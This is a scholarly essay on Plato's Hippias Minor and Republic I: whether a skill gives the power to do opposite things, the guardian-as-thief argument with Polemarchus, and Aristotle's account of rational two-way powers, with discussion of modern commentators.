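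Scholars who accuse Socrates of shifting the meaning of "better" disagree about how he does it. Hoerber thinks that he uses two Greek words for "better", *ameinōn* and *beltiōn*, and that only the second has a moral sense. Weiss replies that Socrates also uses *beltiōn* of tools, as he does of the rudder at 374e. W. K. C. Guthrie (1975) finds the ambiguity in "good", which can mean technically accomplished or morally good, and adds that Socrates confuses being able and willing to do something with merely being able to do it. Mulhern sees double meanings in "good", "better" and "voluntary". On his account, "voluntary" can refer to what is in our power or to what we normally wish, and the man who has it in his power to do wrong is better only in the sense of being more able. Guthrie and Mulhern seem closer to the truth than Hoerber, since Socrates moves between ability and character without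 changing his vocabulary.

### The argument about justice

Hippias denies that voluntary wrongdoers appear better to him, so Socrates tries a new argument that is explicitly about justice (375d–376b).

1. Justice is a power, or knowledge, or both.
2. If justice is a power of the soul, the more powerful soul is more just.
3. If justice is knowledge, the wiser soul is more just and the more ignorant soul more unjust.
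4. If justice is both, the soul that has both is more just.
5. The more powerful and wiser soul is better, and has more power to do both fine and disgraceful things.
6. When this soul does disgraceful things, it does them voluntarily, through power and craft, and one or both of these belong to justice.
7. To do injustice is to do bad things, and not to do injustice is to do fine things.
8. So the more powerful and better soul, when it does injustice, will do it voluntarily, and the bad soul will do it involuntarily.
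9. A good man has a good soul, and a bad man has a bad one.
10. So it belongs to the good man to do injustice voluntarily and to the bad man to do it involuntarily, and whoever does it voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

The copy of Fowler's translation on Perseus, an online library of Greek and Latin texts, has a mistake in the second step. At 375e it reads "Then injustice is a power of the soul", presumably because "if justice" became "injustice". The Greek has "if justice is a power of the soul", and Jowett also translates it as a condition. Socrates is working through the three possibilities for what justice might be, and he never claims that injustice is a power.

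Hippias accepts these three possibilities without discussion. Guthrie wonders why, and doubts that this follows from what he takes to be Hippias's earlier admission that no one can perform an action without the power and skill for it. Weiss answers that Hippias made no such admission, and that justice is in any case a state of the soul from which actions come. But Guthrie's question remains, since a settled wish to treat people fairly would also be a state of the soul, and it is not obviously either a power or knowledge. Hippias himself had just defended Achilles by mentioning his good heart.

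The second step also claims too much. Socrates asks whether justice is "a sort of power". If it is, having more of that power makes a soul more just, but having more power in general need not. Sight is a power of the body, yet stronger arms don't improve it. A general who learns to move an army twice as fast has a more powerful soul in one respect, but he is no more just. Socrates justifies the step by saying that he and Hippias "found" the more powerful soul to be better, but they had found this only for archery, medicine and similar pursuits.

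The third step has the same weakness. If any gain in knowledge were a gain in justice, a good astronomer would be more just than an honest shepherd, and Hippias, who has mastered more arts than anyone, would be the most just man in Greece. Justice could require both power and knowledge, but the fourth step doesn't settle how to rank a soul with more power against one with more knowledge.

A narrower version of the argument avoids these difficulties. Suppose justice consists only in knowing what people deserve and having the power to give it to them. Then the soul with more of this knowledge and power is more just. An executor who knows what each heir deserves can divide an estate fairly. He can also cheat the youngest heir of a tenth of her share and make the accounts look right, while a muddled executor may cheat her when he is trying to be fair. The competent executor does injustice through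 the same knowledge he would use to do justice, as the sixth step requires. So the soul that can do injustice at will is also the more just soul. But Hippias has no reason to accept that justice consists only in this knowledge and power, because he thinks a man who uses them to cheat an heir is unjust.

Socrates next says that to do injustice is to do bad things. But he has been counting slow running and bad singing as bad things, and neither is unjust. If "bad things" now means only unjust things, the earlier examples no longer fall under it. He also says that not doing injustice is doing fine things, but a sleeping man does no injustice and nothing fine.

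In the eighth step, Socrates claims that the better soul does injustice only voluntarily and the bad soul only involuntarily. But experts make mistakes, and a fair and learned judge may condemn an innocent man because a witness has forged a document. The claim about the bad soul is even less plausible, since burglars generally know that the house belongs to someone else. If the claim were true, every deliberate burglar would have a good soul. Hippias should have objected here. Socrates needs the claim to reach his conclusion, because if bad men sometimes do injustice voluntarily too, the voluntary wrongdoer could be either good or bad.

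At the ninth step, "better" comes to mean "a better person". Having a good horse, good eyes or a good rudder doesn't make someone a good man, but Socrates says that having a good soul does. In the previous steps, the good soul was the one with more power and knowledge, but his claim sounds obviously true because we normally call someone's soul good when he is honest and kind. Hippias agrees, "But surely he has," probably thinking of Achilles.

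Sprague thinks this change of meaning is the main fallacy. In her view, Socrates moves from having the power to do evil to being powerful, and from there to being morally better, without naming any activity for the good man to be skilled at except being a man. Weiss replies that he has named one, justice. On her reading, "good" means "good at justice" throughout, and the conclusion is that the person most skilled in justice is the one who could do injustice whenever he wished.

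Weiss's reading makes the conclusion reasonable and fits Socrates' questions about power and knowledge. But if she is right, Hippias' point about the laws stands, because the laws deal with how people use their skill. She also has to take "a good man" in an unusual sense exactly where Hippias answers as if it had its usual one.

### Callard's defence

The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Being Good at Being Bad* (2022), denies that Socrates relies uncritically on an analogy between justice and craft. She thinks he has noticed that in any activity that can go well or badly, a person who breaks the norm on purpose is better at it than a person who breaks it by accident. An expert archer can be sure of missing on purpose, while a novice who wants to miss may hit the target. The same applies to justice because acting justly is also something one can do well or badly, whether or not anyone can teach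 it as a craft.

The variety of Socrates' examples is good evidence for Callard's reading. Striking a graceful posture, seeing clearly and walking without a limp are not crafts, so anyone who thinks Socrates is reasoning only from crafts has to explain why he spends so long on these examples.

Like the wrestling example, her principle requires that the person who breaks the norm on purpose could have kept it. With this condition it holds for many activities, but it is less convincing where meaning well is part of doing the thing well. Suppose one man forgets his friend's birthday and another ignores it because he wants to hurt her. The second man remembered the date and knew what would please her, so he has some abilities that a good friend needs, but few people would say that he is better at friendship. If justice is like friendship in this respect, deliberate injustice is a failure at justice,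 and acting knowingly doesn't make the failure any smaller.

Callard accepts that, on her reading, Socrates' argument makes power, rather than its exercise, central to ethics, so he cares more about having virtue than about acting on it. This explains why Socrates can call the voluntary wrongdoer good without praising anything he does. It also means that a man could have the power of justice, use it only to cheat people, and still have what matters most, which Hippias would find as terrible as the original conclusion.

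### Xenophon's version

The historian Xenophon, also a follower of Socrates, gives a shorter version of this argument in *Memorabilia* (IV.2), his recollections of Socrates. In it, Socrates questions Euthydemus, a young man who collects the books of wise men and hopes to become a statesman. Euthydemus claims that he is as just as anyone and can list the works of justice as a carpenter can point out his own. Socrates draws up two columns, one for justice and one for injustice, and Euthydemus puts lying, deceit, mischief and enslavement under injustice.

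The list soon turns out to have exceptions. A general may justly deceive an enemy and plunder his goods, so Euthydemus restricts the rule to friends. But he then agrees that a general may justly lie about reinforcements to encourage his own frightened army, and that a father may justly pass off medicine as food to cure a son who refuses to take it. Socrates then asks about people who deceive their friends in order to harm them, and whether intentional or unintentional deception is more unjust. Euthydemus says he has lost confidence in his answers, but ventures that the intentional kind is.

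Euthydemus next agrees with Socrates that there is a science of justice, as there is of letters. He says that a man who makes mistakes in writing and reading on purpose is more literate than one who makes them by accident, "for he can always be accurate when he chooses". He also agrees that the intentional deceiver knows what is just and the unintentional one doesn't, and that the man who knows what is just is more just, as the man who knows letters is more literate. These answers imply that the intentional deceiver is more just, although Euthydemus has just called intentional deception more unjust.

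In this version Socrates asks who is more literate and who is more just, not who is "better", and he doesn't use the examples of runners, rudders or slaves. He therefore doesn't need to argue from a better performer to a better possession and then to a better person. He still relies on the claim that knowing what is just makes someone just, which is the third step of Plato's argument. The comparison with letters makes this claim look more plausible than it is. We call people literate because they can read and write, so a man who misspells every word on purpose is still literate. But we call people just at least partly because of how they treat others.

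Xenophon is weak evidence that the historical Socrates argued this way, because he may have taken the idea from Plato. But his account shows how the argument could serve a purpose other than proving its conclusion. Euthydemus accepts the last step with "Apparently; but here again I don't feel sure of my own meaning." Soon afterwards he admits his dismay that, after so much study, he can't answer a question about things one ought to know. Socrates then asks him whether he has ever been to Delphi and noticed the words "Know thyself" on the temple.

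## Why the good guardian is also a clever thief

With Polemarchus, as with Hippias, Socrates makes a good man look like a wrongdoer. This time he starts from a view of justice that most Greeks shared and asks what sort of expert the just man would be, without asking whether anyone acts voluntarily.

### From a debt to a craft

Polemarchus has to reconcile Simonides' saying about rendering to each his due with the case of the madman and his weapons. He answers that friends owe each other good, so returning gold to a friend whom it will harm isn't giving him his due. An enemy is due some evil. "Due" now means "fitting", and Socrates restates the definition as doing good to friends and evil to enemies. Shorey calls this the formula of traditional Greek morality, and notes that Xenophon and the orator Isocrates often express it. The philosopher Sean McAleer, in *Fathers and Sons*, objects that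 it leaves out most of the people we meet, who are neither friends nor enemies.

When Socrates asks which art gives what to whom, Polemarchus replies that, if they follow the examples of medicine and cookery, justice is the art that gives benefits and harms to friends and enemies. Socrates introduced the word "art" (*technê*), and Simonides' saying doesn't require it, since a man can repay a loan without being an expert in anything. McAleer considers this the crucial move and thinks Polemarchus should have questioned it.

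Polemarchus soon accepts that one craft can both help and harm, before anyone mentions a thief. When Socrates asks who is most able to benefit friends and harm enemies in matters of disease and health, Polemarchus names the doctor, and for the dangers of the sea he names the pilot. By his own definition the just man also does both, and Socrates only has to find out what the harm would look like.

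### A craft for things nobody is using

Polemarchus says that the just man is most able to help and harm in war, as an ally. But a doctor is useless to the healthy and a pilot to people on land, so Socrates asks whether the just man is useless in peacetime. Polemarchus denies it. In peacetime farming is useful for providing crops and cobbling for providing shoes, and he suggests that justice is useful for *symbolaia*, or contracts involving money. Socrates replaces this with a broader word for partnerships, which lets him bring in partners of every kind.

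The just man is a worse partner than a draughts-player at draughts, a builder at laying bricks, or a harpist at striking the strings. Polemarchus retreats to partnerships in money. But partners who are buying a horse want someone who knows horses, and partners who are buying a ship want a shipwright or a pilot. That leaves only money that its owner wants to deposit and keep safe. Socrates concludes that justice is useful for money only when the money is useless. Similarly, justice is useful for storing a scythe, a shield or a lyre, but using one takes the art of the vinedresser, the soldier or the musician. Justice therefore can't be worth much. According to Shorey, this is a standard kind of refutation in Plato's shorter dialogues, in which a definition that makes a virtue useless must be wrong because a virtue must be something good.

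The effect depends partly on the Greek word *achrêstos*, which can mean either "unused" or "useless". Money in a locked chest is unused, but its owner doesn't think it useless. Socrates also ignores money lent at interest.

Socrates makes a more serious mistake when he compares partners. If two neighbours buy a horse together, each wants the other to know about horses and not to take a secret commission from the seller. Socrates makes Polemarchus choose between an expert and a just man. McAleer says that Polemarchus should have called this a false dilemma, because one person can be both. A just builder is no better at building, but he is a better partner because he is less likely to cheat.

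If this is right, justice matters wherever people do things together, so Polemarchus would not have found a separate subject for it. Shorey sees a general difficulty in that justice must be as definite as the special crafts and yet apply to everything. He thinks only the theory in the later books of the *Republic* meets both requirements.

Still, Polemarchus' last answer was natural. Banks were rare, and Shorey says that returning a deposit was the typical example of just conduct throughout antiquity. Herodotus (6.86) tells of a man from Miletus who left money with a Spartan, Glaucus, because of his reputation for justice. Glaucus didn't need a burglar's skill to steal the money, because it was already in his house. When the man's sons came to collect it, he claimed not to remember, and then asked the oracle at Delphi whether he could keep it by swearing a false oath.

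### The boxer, the disease and the army

Socrates next asks Polemarchus to agree to three cases. The man who is best at striking a blow, in boxing or any other fight, is also best at guarding against one. The man who knows best how to guard against a disease is also best at giving it to others undetected. The good guardian of an army is also the man who can steal the enemy's plans. Socrates infers that a skilful guardian of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so if the just man is good at guarding money, he is also good at stealing it.

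Socrates moves from one case to the next by using two forms of the Greek verb *phylattein*. The active means "to keep safe". The middle, which Greek uses when the subject acts for himself or on himself, means "to guard against". Socrates had been talking about keeping scythes and shields safe, but he changes to the middle for the boxer, who isn't looking after anything for anyone else when he ducks. Shorey observes that this change helps Socrates move from guarding to guarding against. With the army, Socrates returns to the sense of keeping safe.

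The other verb is *kleptein*, which means "to steal" but also "to do something by stealth", and Greek writers used it for surprise operations in war. Shorey keeps the pun by translating it as "stealing a march". A general who steals a march deceives an enemy who had no reason to trust him, which is quite different from robbing someone who trusted him. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia* (III.1), Socrates lists being good at guarding and at stealing among the qualities a general needs.

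The sentence about disease raises a different problem, because editors have emended the Greek. In the version Shorey translates, the expert escapes notice when he gives someone the disease. This suits the argument well, since secretly infecting someone resembles theft. If "escaping notice" went with guarding instead, the expert would merely be good at avoiding the disease, and the example would have less to do with theft.

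The cases also differ in what Socrates infers from what, and in who suffers.

| Case | Socrates starts from | He infers | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | Skill at striking | Skill at guarding against blows | The opponent |
| Disease | Skill at guarding against it | Skill at giving it undetected | Whoever the expert infects |
| Army | Skill at stealing the enemy's plans | Being a good guardian of one's own army | The enemy |
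| Money | Skill at guarding it | Skill at stealing it | The depositor |

Only the disease case directly supports the rule that a good guardian is also a clever thief, because it is the only one in which Socrates argues from guarding to attacking. The boxer and the general would better support the claim that a good attacker makes a good guardian. Socrates never says that every thief is a good guardian, and that would be hard to believe. The boxer and the general also protect one thing and attack another, whereas the just man would be stealing the very money he was guarding.

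### Testing the rule about guardians

The best argument for the rule is that a guardian has to know how someone might take the thing he is guarding. McAleer's example is network security, where the person best at protecting a computer network is also best at hacking into one because she knows where the weak spots are. The rule is also more plausible than its converse. A burglar can rob a warehouse after finding one loose shutter, but he would be a bad watchman unless he could also think of the other ways in.

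But people often guard things without knowing much about stealing. Someone can bury a jar of coins in his garden, tell nobody, and keep it safe for years without knowing how to rob his neighbour. A traveller who boils his water guards well against disease, but he may not know how to infect anyone secretly. Some boxers defend well but punch feebly. Stealing also requires things that guarding doesn't, such as the nerve to face the owner afterwards.

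The rule that a good guardian is also a clever thief is therefore true only of people who guard a thing by knowing how someone might take it, and even they may be too clumsy to take it themselves. People who hold deposits can also steal them, but this is less interesting, because anyone who has your money can keep it. Honest and dishonest men share this power, so we learn no more about the just man from it than we learned about Achilles from his power to lie about his plans.

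The thief also differs from the experts in the *Hippias Minor*. The runner who dawdles and the calculator who gives a wrong answer do badly by the standards of their own crafts. The clever thief pursues an opposite end and achieves it, so his theft is not a failed attempt at guarding, just as a poisoning is not a failed cure. A treasurer who left the door unlocked on purpose would be closer to the slow runner, and that takes no skill. Socrates had to assume that the slow runner could have run faster, but a thief who empties a well-guarded chest unnoticed has shown his skill by doing so. But Socrates claims less in the *Republic*, where he doesn't say that someone who steals on purpose is better than anyone else.

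### Autolycus

After concluding that the just man is a kind of thief, Socrates suggests that Polemarchus got the idea from Homer. In the *Odyssey* (19.395), he says, Homer approves of Autolycus, Odysseus' maternal grandfather (Shorey's translation says uncle), who "was gifted beyond all men in thievery and perjury". The joke has some basis in Homer, who calls Autolycus *esthlos*, "good" or "noble", in the same passage. Socrates is teasing Polemarchus for relying on poets, and Shorey thinks Plato is also mocking the fashion for tracing all wisdom back to Homer.

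Socrates then says that, according to Polemarchus, Homer and Simonides, justice seems to be a kind of stealing that benefits friends and harms enemies. The reference to friends and enemies makes the conclusion harder to escape. Without it, Socrates would be moving from "expert at stealing" to "thief", as he moved from "able to lie" to "liar" with Hippias, and we could reply that a locksmith isn't a burglar. But Polemarchus' just man is supposed to harm his enemies, so if an enemy unwisely left money with him, he would apparently have a duty to keep it. Weiss, in *Polemarchus* (2025), asks whether a skill of justice wouldn't endorse thieving that helps friends and harms enemies.

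Polemarchus could have accepted this, as Xenophon's Euthydemus accepted that a general may justly plunder an enemy. Instead he says that he no longer knows what he meant, though he still believes that justice benefits friends and harms enemies.

### What Plato meant the argument to do

The argument depends on four main assumptions.

1. Justice is doing good to friends and harm to enemies.
2. Justice is a craft.
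3. The work of this craft in peacetime is keeping deposits safe.
4. A skilful guardian of something is also a skilful thief of it.

Scholars disagree about which of the argument's premises Plato wanted his readers to give up. Shorey, who thinks the fallacy is deliberate, blames the principle that the arts are capacities for opposites. He also notes that Polemarchus says only that the argument "certainly points that way", which may mean Polemarchus senses something wrong, though Shorey admits that Plato's characters often talk like this. The puns on "guard" and "steal" can't fully explain what is wrong with the argument, because McAleer's example of the computer network doesn't depend on either of them.

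McAleer blames the second assumption, that justice is a craft. He points out that if this assumption and the definition of justice together lead to an absurd conclusion, Polemarchus can keep his definition and reject the assumption. McAleer's independent reason for rejecting it is that crafts are morally neutral, whereas having a virtue always makes a person morally better. This may be correct, but the examples of the boxer and the doctor aren't enough to establish it. They show at most what the boxer and the doctor are able to do, and a craft could give its owner the power to do harm without being neutral about whether he should.

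Terence Irwin also blames the craft analogy, but he thinks it was Socrates' own mistake. According to Weiss's *Appreciating Republic 1* (2025), Irwin holds that Plato made the analogy prominent in Book I to expose weaknesses in Socrates' views on justice. C. D. C. Reeve thinks that all of Socrates' arguments in Book I are poor and that Plato wants us to see this. Both believe that Plato drops the analogy after Book I. Weiss replies that Socrates uses it to establish that a ruler's job is to care for the people he rules, a principle that lasts throughout the *Republic*. Socrates also compares the just man to craftsmen again soon after the thief argument, in support of a conclusion he seems to believe.

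Weiss thinks the craft analogy is fair when Socrates uses it against Polemarchus. Cephalus' justice consists of following rules, such as paying one's debts, which ordinary people can manage, and Socrates never compares it to a craft. Polemarchus' just man has to hand out benefits and harms correctly, so he needs expertise. On this reading, the thief is a problem for people who think of justice as a special skill of rewarding and punishing, and not for honest people like Cephalus. However, Polemarchus reaches the thief through the example of deposits, and returning a deposit is just what Cephalus' honest man does. Weiss's distinction is therefore least clear where Socrates draws his conclusion.

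*Republic Book one on the Nature of Justice* suggests that Polemarchus should have said the just man chooses to use whatever art he knows to help his friends or harm his enemies, since knowledge can be used either to help or to harm. Justice would then determine how a doctor uses medicine, without needing a subject of its own. This also answers the argument about unused things, because a just doctor acts justly every time he treats a patient. Aristotle later made a related reply by distinguishing a settled state of character from a capacity. With this defence, Polemarchus could admit that good guardians know how to steal and still deny that the just man is a thief. He would still have to defend harming enemies, which Socrates attacks next.

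### Friends who only seem good

Socrates asks whether a man's friends are the people who seem good to him or the people who really are. Polemarchus says that men love those they suppose to be good. But they are often wrong, so by his definition it would be just for them to help bad people and harm good ones. Socrates adds that good people are just and "incapable of injustice", so it would be just to wrong people who do no wrong. Polemarchus rejects this and says instead that it is just to harm the unjust and benefit the just. Then a man who has misjudged people ought to harm his friends and benefit his enemies, which is the opposite of what Simonides was supposed to mean.

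Polemarchus solves the problem by redefining a friend as someone who both seems and is good, and an enemy as someone who both seems and is bad. This leaves out people who are better or worse than they seem, and Socrates says nothing about them. He treats good men as friends and bad men as enemies, so justice now means helping friends who are good and harming enemies who are bad.

Shorey's translation "incapable of injustice" is surprising so soon after Socrates has described the just man as an expert thief. The Greek (*hoioi mê adikein*) means something more like "the kind of people who don't do injustice", and a man of this kind can still know how to rob a chest. A page after describing the just man by his skill, Socrates has begun, with Polemarchus' agreement, to describe him by what he is disposed to do.

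### Musicians and the unmusical

Socrates then asks whether a good man should harm anyone at all. Polemarchus says he should harm people who are both bad and his enemies. Socrates replies that harming horses or dogs makes them worse in the virtue of their own kind, so harming men makes them worse in human virtue. Justice is human virtue, so men whom we harm become more unjust. But musicians can't make people unmusical by music, nor can horsemen make people bad at riding by horsemanship, so just men can't make people unjust by justice. Just as heat doesn't chill things and dryness doesn't moisten them, it isn't the work of the good man to harm. Socrates concludes that harming people is never just, and this time Polemarchus agrees wholeheartedly.

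Shorey says Plato was the first to affirm this idea. McAleer infers that punishment would be just only if it aimed to improve the offender, though it might still hurt him, since pain isn't always harm. Socrates says the opposite view must have come from Periander, a tyrant of Corinth, Perdiccas, Xerxes, a king of Persia, Ismenias the Theban, or some other rich man who *thought* he had great power. Shorey connects the remark with Socrates' view in the *Gorgias* that doing as one likes isn't power unless one likes what is good. By the definition of power in the *Hippias Minor*, Xerxes would have had a great deal of it.

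Polemarchus accepts the argument too easily. He had been thinking of ordinary harm, such as killing an enemy or taking his cattle, but Socrates takes harming someone to mean making him less just. Shorey observes that the conclusion follows immediately if we assume that justice is the whole of human excellence, because then only becoming less just counts as real harm. But if I steal a man's cloak, he gets cold without obviously becoming less just. If he is no less just, I haven't harmed him in Socrates' sense, and the argument doesn't by itself forbid the theft.

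The principle about musicians is also doubtful. McAleer mentions that sharp knives become dull through use, but replies that Cook Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, has kept his knife sharp for nineteen years by cutting only through the spaces between the joints. A violinist could be a better counterexample, since she might play so beautifully that an amateur in the audience gives up the violin for good.

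This principle is hard to reconcile with the rule about guardians. If the man who best guards against disease is best at giving it, we would expect the musician to be best at making people unmusical. A teacher who knows which bad habits are hardest to unlearn could ruin a pupil more thoroughly than an amateur. Yet Polemarchus says it is "impossible" for musicians to make people unmusical. Socrates had asked whether they *are able* (*dynantai*) to do it, so he is talking about ability, as he was with disease.

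Perhaps the important words are "by the art of music". A teacher who deliberately ruins a pupil uses his knowledge of music, but he isn't teaching him music. In this sense, nobody makes people unmusical by music, and the just man doesn't make people unjust by acting justly. (Thrasymachus soon uses a similar restriction when he says that a craftsman who makes a mistake is not, strictly speaking, acting as a craftsman.) But nobody steals by guarding, either. A treasurer who runs off with the money is no longer guarding it. If we apply the restriction to the musician but not to the guardian, we are using two standards.

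The comparison with heat makes the problem worse, because a fire can only warm things, while Socrates has just argued that a doctor's knowledge lets him do either of two opposite things. If goodness works like heat, musicians and horsemen are bad analogies for it, but if it works like a craft, "impossible" is too strong.

The two passages can't both be true as Socrates states them. If being just never involves harming anyone, it can't also make a man a kind of thief, at least if stealing is harm. Part of each can still be true. A man who knows how to protect money may also know how to steal it, even if harming people is not the work of justice, just as a doctor may know how to poison although poisoning isn't a doctor's work.

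Weiss avoids the conflict by giving the expert in justice a different task from the one Polemarchus gave him. She takes Socrates' comparison with heat to imply that this expert makes everyone better, meaning more just in the ordinary sense, whether or not they are his friends. Someone with this task would have no reason to steal. But a person who understood how to make others just would presumably also know what corrupts them, and the rule about guardians would apply to him as it does to the doctor. To show that the expert would never use this knowledge to corrupt anyone, Socrates would have to say something about what the expert wants. He tells Polemarchus only that good people are the kind who don't do injustice.

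## How one skill can produce opposite results

Socrates mostly uses examples to get Hippias and Polemarchus to accept that a skill gives someone the ability to produce opposite results. His remark about the ignorant man who tells the truth by accident doesn't explain why being able to do one thing should generally make someone able to do its opposite. Plato hints at an explanation in two other dialogues, and Aristotle later worked one out.

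### Knowing the better and the worse

In Plato's *Ion* (531d–532b), Socrates questions a rhapsode, a professional reciter of poetry, who speaks brilliantly about Homer but has nothing to say about other poets. Socrates asks him to imagine several people talking about numbers, one of them better than the rest. Whoever can pick out the good speaker can also pick out the bad ones, because he knows arithmetic. The same is true of a doctor listening to people discuss wholesome food. Ion has admitted that the other poets deal with the same subjects as Homer, only less well, so he ought to be able to talk about all of them. Ion protests that he dozes off when anyone mentions another poet and wakes up at Homer's name. Socrates concludes that Ion's ability to speak about Homer doesn't come from craft.

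In the *Phaedo* (97d), Socrates recalls how pleased he was to hear that Anaxagoras made Mind the cause of everything. He thought that if Mind arranges each thing for the best, we need only ask what is best for a thing. We would then also know what is worse for it, because the same knowledge covers both.

This is plausible, since anyone who can tell which notes are in tune can also tell which aren't. But the arithmetician in the *Ion* only judges what other people say, and a wine taster can tell good wine from bad without knowing how to make wine. The two passages support a claim about recognising opposites, whereas the two-way claim is about producing them.

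One way to get from recognising opposites to producing them starts with medicine. Many Greeks thought that health depended on the right balance of hot and cold. As Nawar (2021) points out in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, a good doctor would then have to be able to cool a feverish patient and warm a chilled one. Someone who can do both can also push a healthy body out of balance in either direction. Nawar grants that Plato doesn't develop this thought in much detail. The idea fits crafts that adjust something between too much and too little, such as tuning a lyre or seasoning a stew, but it fits arithmetic less well, because someone calculating doesn't reach an answer by moving a number up and down.

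### Fire and the doctor

In *Metaphysics* Theta 2 (IX.2), Aristotle explains how one skill can produce opposite results, in a way that should cover every craft. He has just defined a power as an origin of change in something else, or in the thing itself considered as something else, as when a doctor treats herself as a patient. Fire has a power in this sense, but not by Socrates' definition in the *Hippias Minor*, because it doesn't wish for anything.

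Aristotle divides powers into rational ones, which involve a *logos* (a rational account of what something is), and non-rational ones, which don't. He claims that each non-rational power has one effect, while each rational power can have contrary effects. Fire's power is non-rational, so fire can only heat, but crafts are rational powers, so medicine can produce both health and disease.

Thomas Aquinas, commenting on Aristotle's *Metaphysics* Book IX in the thirteenth century, noticed an apparent exception. The sun's heat can cool a body by opening its pores and letting the inner heat escape. He answered that heat causes cold only incidentally, and that its proper effect is to heat.

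Aristotle explains that a fire can heat things but not cool them because it acts by being hot, and nothing can be hot and cold at once in the same respect. Similarly, a man with a cold infects his family by being ill himself. But a doctor acts from what she knows, and she can know about health and disease at the same time, so she can cure people or make them ill, whatever the state of her own body.

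Aristotle argues that knowledge of health brings knowledge of disease because disease is the privation of health, meaning its absence in something that could have it. Knowing about one thing doesn't usually teach us about another, but someone who knows what health is can work out what it is to lack it. In Aquinas's example, if we know what sight is, we know that blindness is the lack of it in a creature that would naturally see.

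Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, shows how the negation has to work using an ancient commentator's definition of health as a due measure of the hot and wet elements in a living being. If we say only that disease is "not a due measure" of these elements, we have said almost nothing, because a triangle isn't one either. We have to say that disease is a lack of due measure in a living being. Aristotle seems to have this restricted negation in mind when he says that the account makes the contrary clear "by denial and removal".

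He also insists that the account covers the two opposites "not in the same way". It applies to health in its own right and to disease only "in a sense, accidentally". Campbell explains that health is a single condition, which we can define without mentioning disease. A body can fall short of health in countless ways, which have in common only that none of them is health, so we can't define disease without mentioning health.

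The asymmetry in this qualification lies in how the doctor understands health and disease. Campbell rejects the suggestion that Aristotle is thinking merely of people's purpose in developing medicine. If Campbell is right, disease would still be a lack of health even if people had invented medicine to weaken their enemies. Whether the doctor's craft also aims at health is a further question, which Socrates and Thrasymachus argue about in *Republic* I.

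So far, the explanation covers only what the doctor understands. Aristotle adds that her knowledge is in a soul, and that a soul has an origin of motion, so it can start either of two opposite processes after linking both to the same account. This goes beyond the *Ion* and the *Phaedo*, where Socrates speaks only of knowing.

The weakest part of the explanation is the assumption that one member of each pair of opposites is the lack of the other. This suits health and disease, or a true answer and a false one, but it fits Socrates' guardian and thief less well. The mere lack of guarding is neglect, as when a watchman falls asleep, and theft involves more than neglect. Someone who knows what it is for money to be safe may also know what it is for money to be unsafe, without yet knowing how to steal it.

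### What decides between the two results

In Theta 5, Aristotle deals with a problem that his explanation creates. Under the right conditions, fire has to burn any flammable thing it meets. If medicine worked like this, a doctor who met a suitable patient would immediately have to produce everything that medicine can produce, making the patient healthy and ill at once. This is impossible, so something besides the skill must determine which result occurs. Aristotle says that it is "desire or will", where "will" translates *prohairesis*, the word for choice.

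Suppose a doctor who thinks of health as a balance of hot and cold sees a badly chilled patient. In Book Zeta of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes how a doctor reasons back from health to an even state of the body, from that to warmth, and from warmth to something he can do at once, such as rubbing the patient. Our doctor can reason this way, but she also knows that illness is a lack of balance, that more cold would take the patient further from balance, and that leaving him beside an open window would make him colder. Her knowledge is the same whether she rubs him or opens the window, and which she does depends on whether she wants him well or ill.

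Things without desires can also produce opposite results. Lukewarm water warms a cold hand and cools a hot one, but the difference comes from the hands, and for any one hand at a given moment the water can do only one of the two. The doctor could heal or harm the same patient in the same condition, so the patient can't be what decides. Aristotle's argument is convincing up to this point, but it is less clear that the remaining factor has to be a desire. A follower of Socrates might say that the doctor's opinion about what is good decides, and that she wants whatever she thinks best.

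If Aristotle is right, medical knowledge alone doesn't determine whether a doctor heals or harms. This is the neutrality claim applied to medicine. The independence claim doesn't follow, because Aristotle doesn't say that learning medicine leaves a person's desires unchanged.

Aristotle says that once the doctor decisively desires one of the results, she must bring it about, provided the patient is there and in a suitable state. If she wants to do both at once, she won't, because her power is not a power to do both together. He also thinks it unnecessary to add "if nothing external prevents it", since having the power already includes the right conditions. Socrates adds a similar qualification in the *Hippias Minor* when he sets aside illness and other hindrances. Nawar thinks Aristotle is almost certainly responding to that passage, but finds Aristotle's reasons unclear.

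If we take Aristotle literally, a doctor seems to lose her skill whenever her patient leaves the room. Stephen Makin, whom Nawar discusses, avoids this by distinguishing having a power from being able to exercise it. Nawar prefers to say that a person with a rational power succeeds most of the time in whichever of the two opposites she attempts. This fits Aristotle's view that the general truths crafts rely on hold only for the most part. It also means a skilled poisoner will sometimes fail, as a skilled healer does.

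### Whether poisoning is an exercise of medicine

Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, among other recent philosophers, have taken up Aristotle's idea and think that agents differ from other things in having two-way powers to act or not to act. In an example from the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*, a plant's circumstances determine that it will grow, but whether a person raises her arm seems to be up to her.

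Kim Frost (2020) raised a dilemma for this view. Either a single description covers both things the power enables someone to do, or none does. If one does, the power has a single kind of exercise and is really one-way. If none does, we seem to have two powers, and no reason to count them as one. Frost thinks acting and not acting have too little in common to be exercises of one power. He thinks healing and harming are better candidates, because a doctor's grasp of a single account explains how she can do both.

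Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two Way Power*, defends her position against Frost. She also thinks Aristotle recognised the kind of power she describes, and cites a sentence in Theta 5, which W. D. Ross translated as "whichever of two things the animal desires decisively, it will do". If Aristotle is talking about animals in general, he can't be talking only about crafts. Campbell replies that the Greek sentence contains no word for "animal", and that Aristotle restricts choice to adult human beings. Campbell seems to be right, since the sentences on either side are about people who have rational powers.

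In a 2026 article, Frost argues that Aristotle treats voluntary action as a separate topic and that his two-way powers have little to do with freedom. The example of the doctor fits this view. If her upbringing had fixed all her desires, she would still know how to make a patient well and how to make him ill, which is all that Theta 2 requires. Whether she could have chosen differently is a question about her choice, which Aristotle treats as distinct from her medical skill.

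Frost and Campbell agree that Aristotle's two-way powers are different from Steward's, but they disagree about what counts as exercising one. Frost, like many scholars of the *Metaphysics*, takes healing a patient and making him ill to be two exercises of medicine. Campbell thinks the doctor instead exercises medicine when she contemplates health or disease and understands what it is. On his view, the patient's condition changes only when the doctor's desire and her reasoning about means are also involved.

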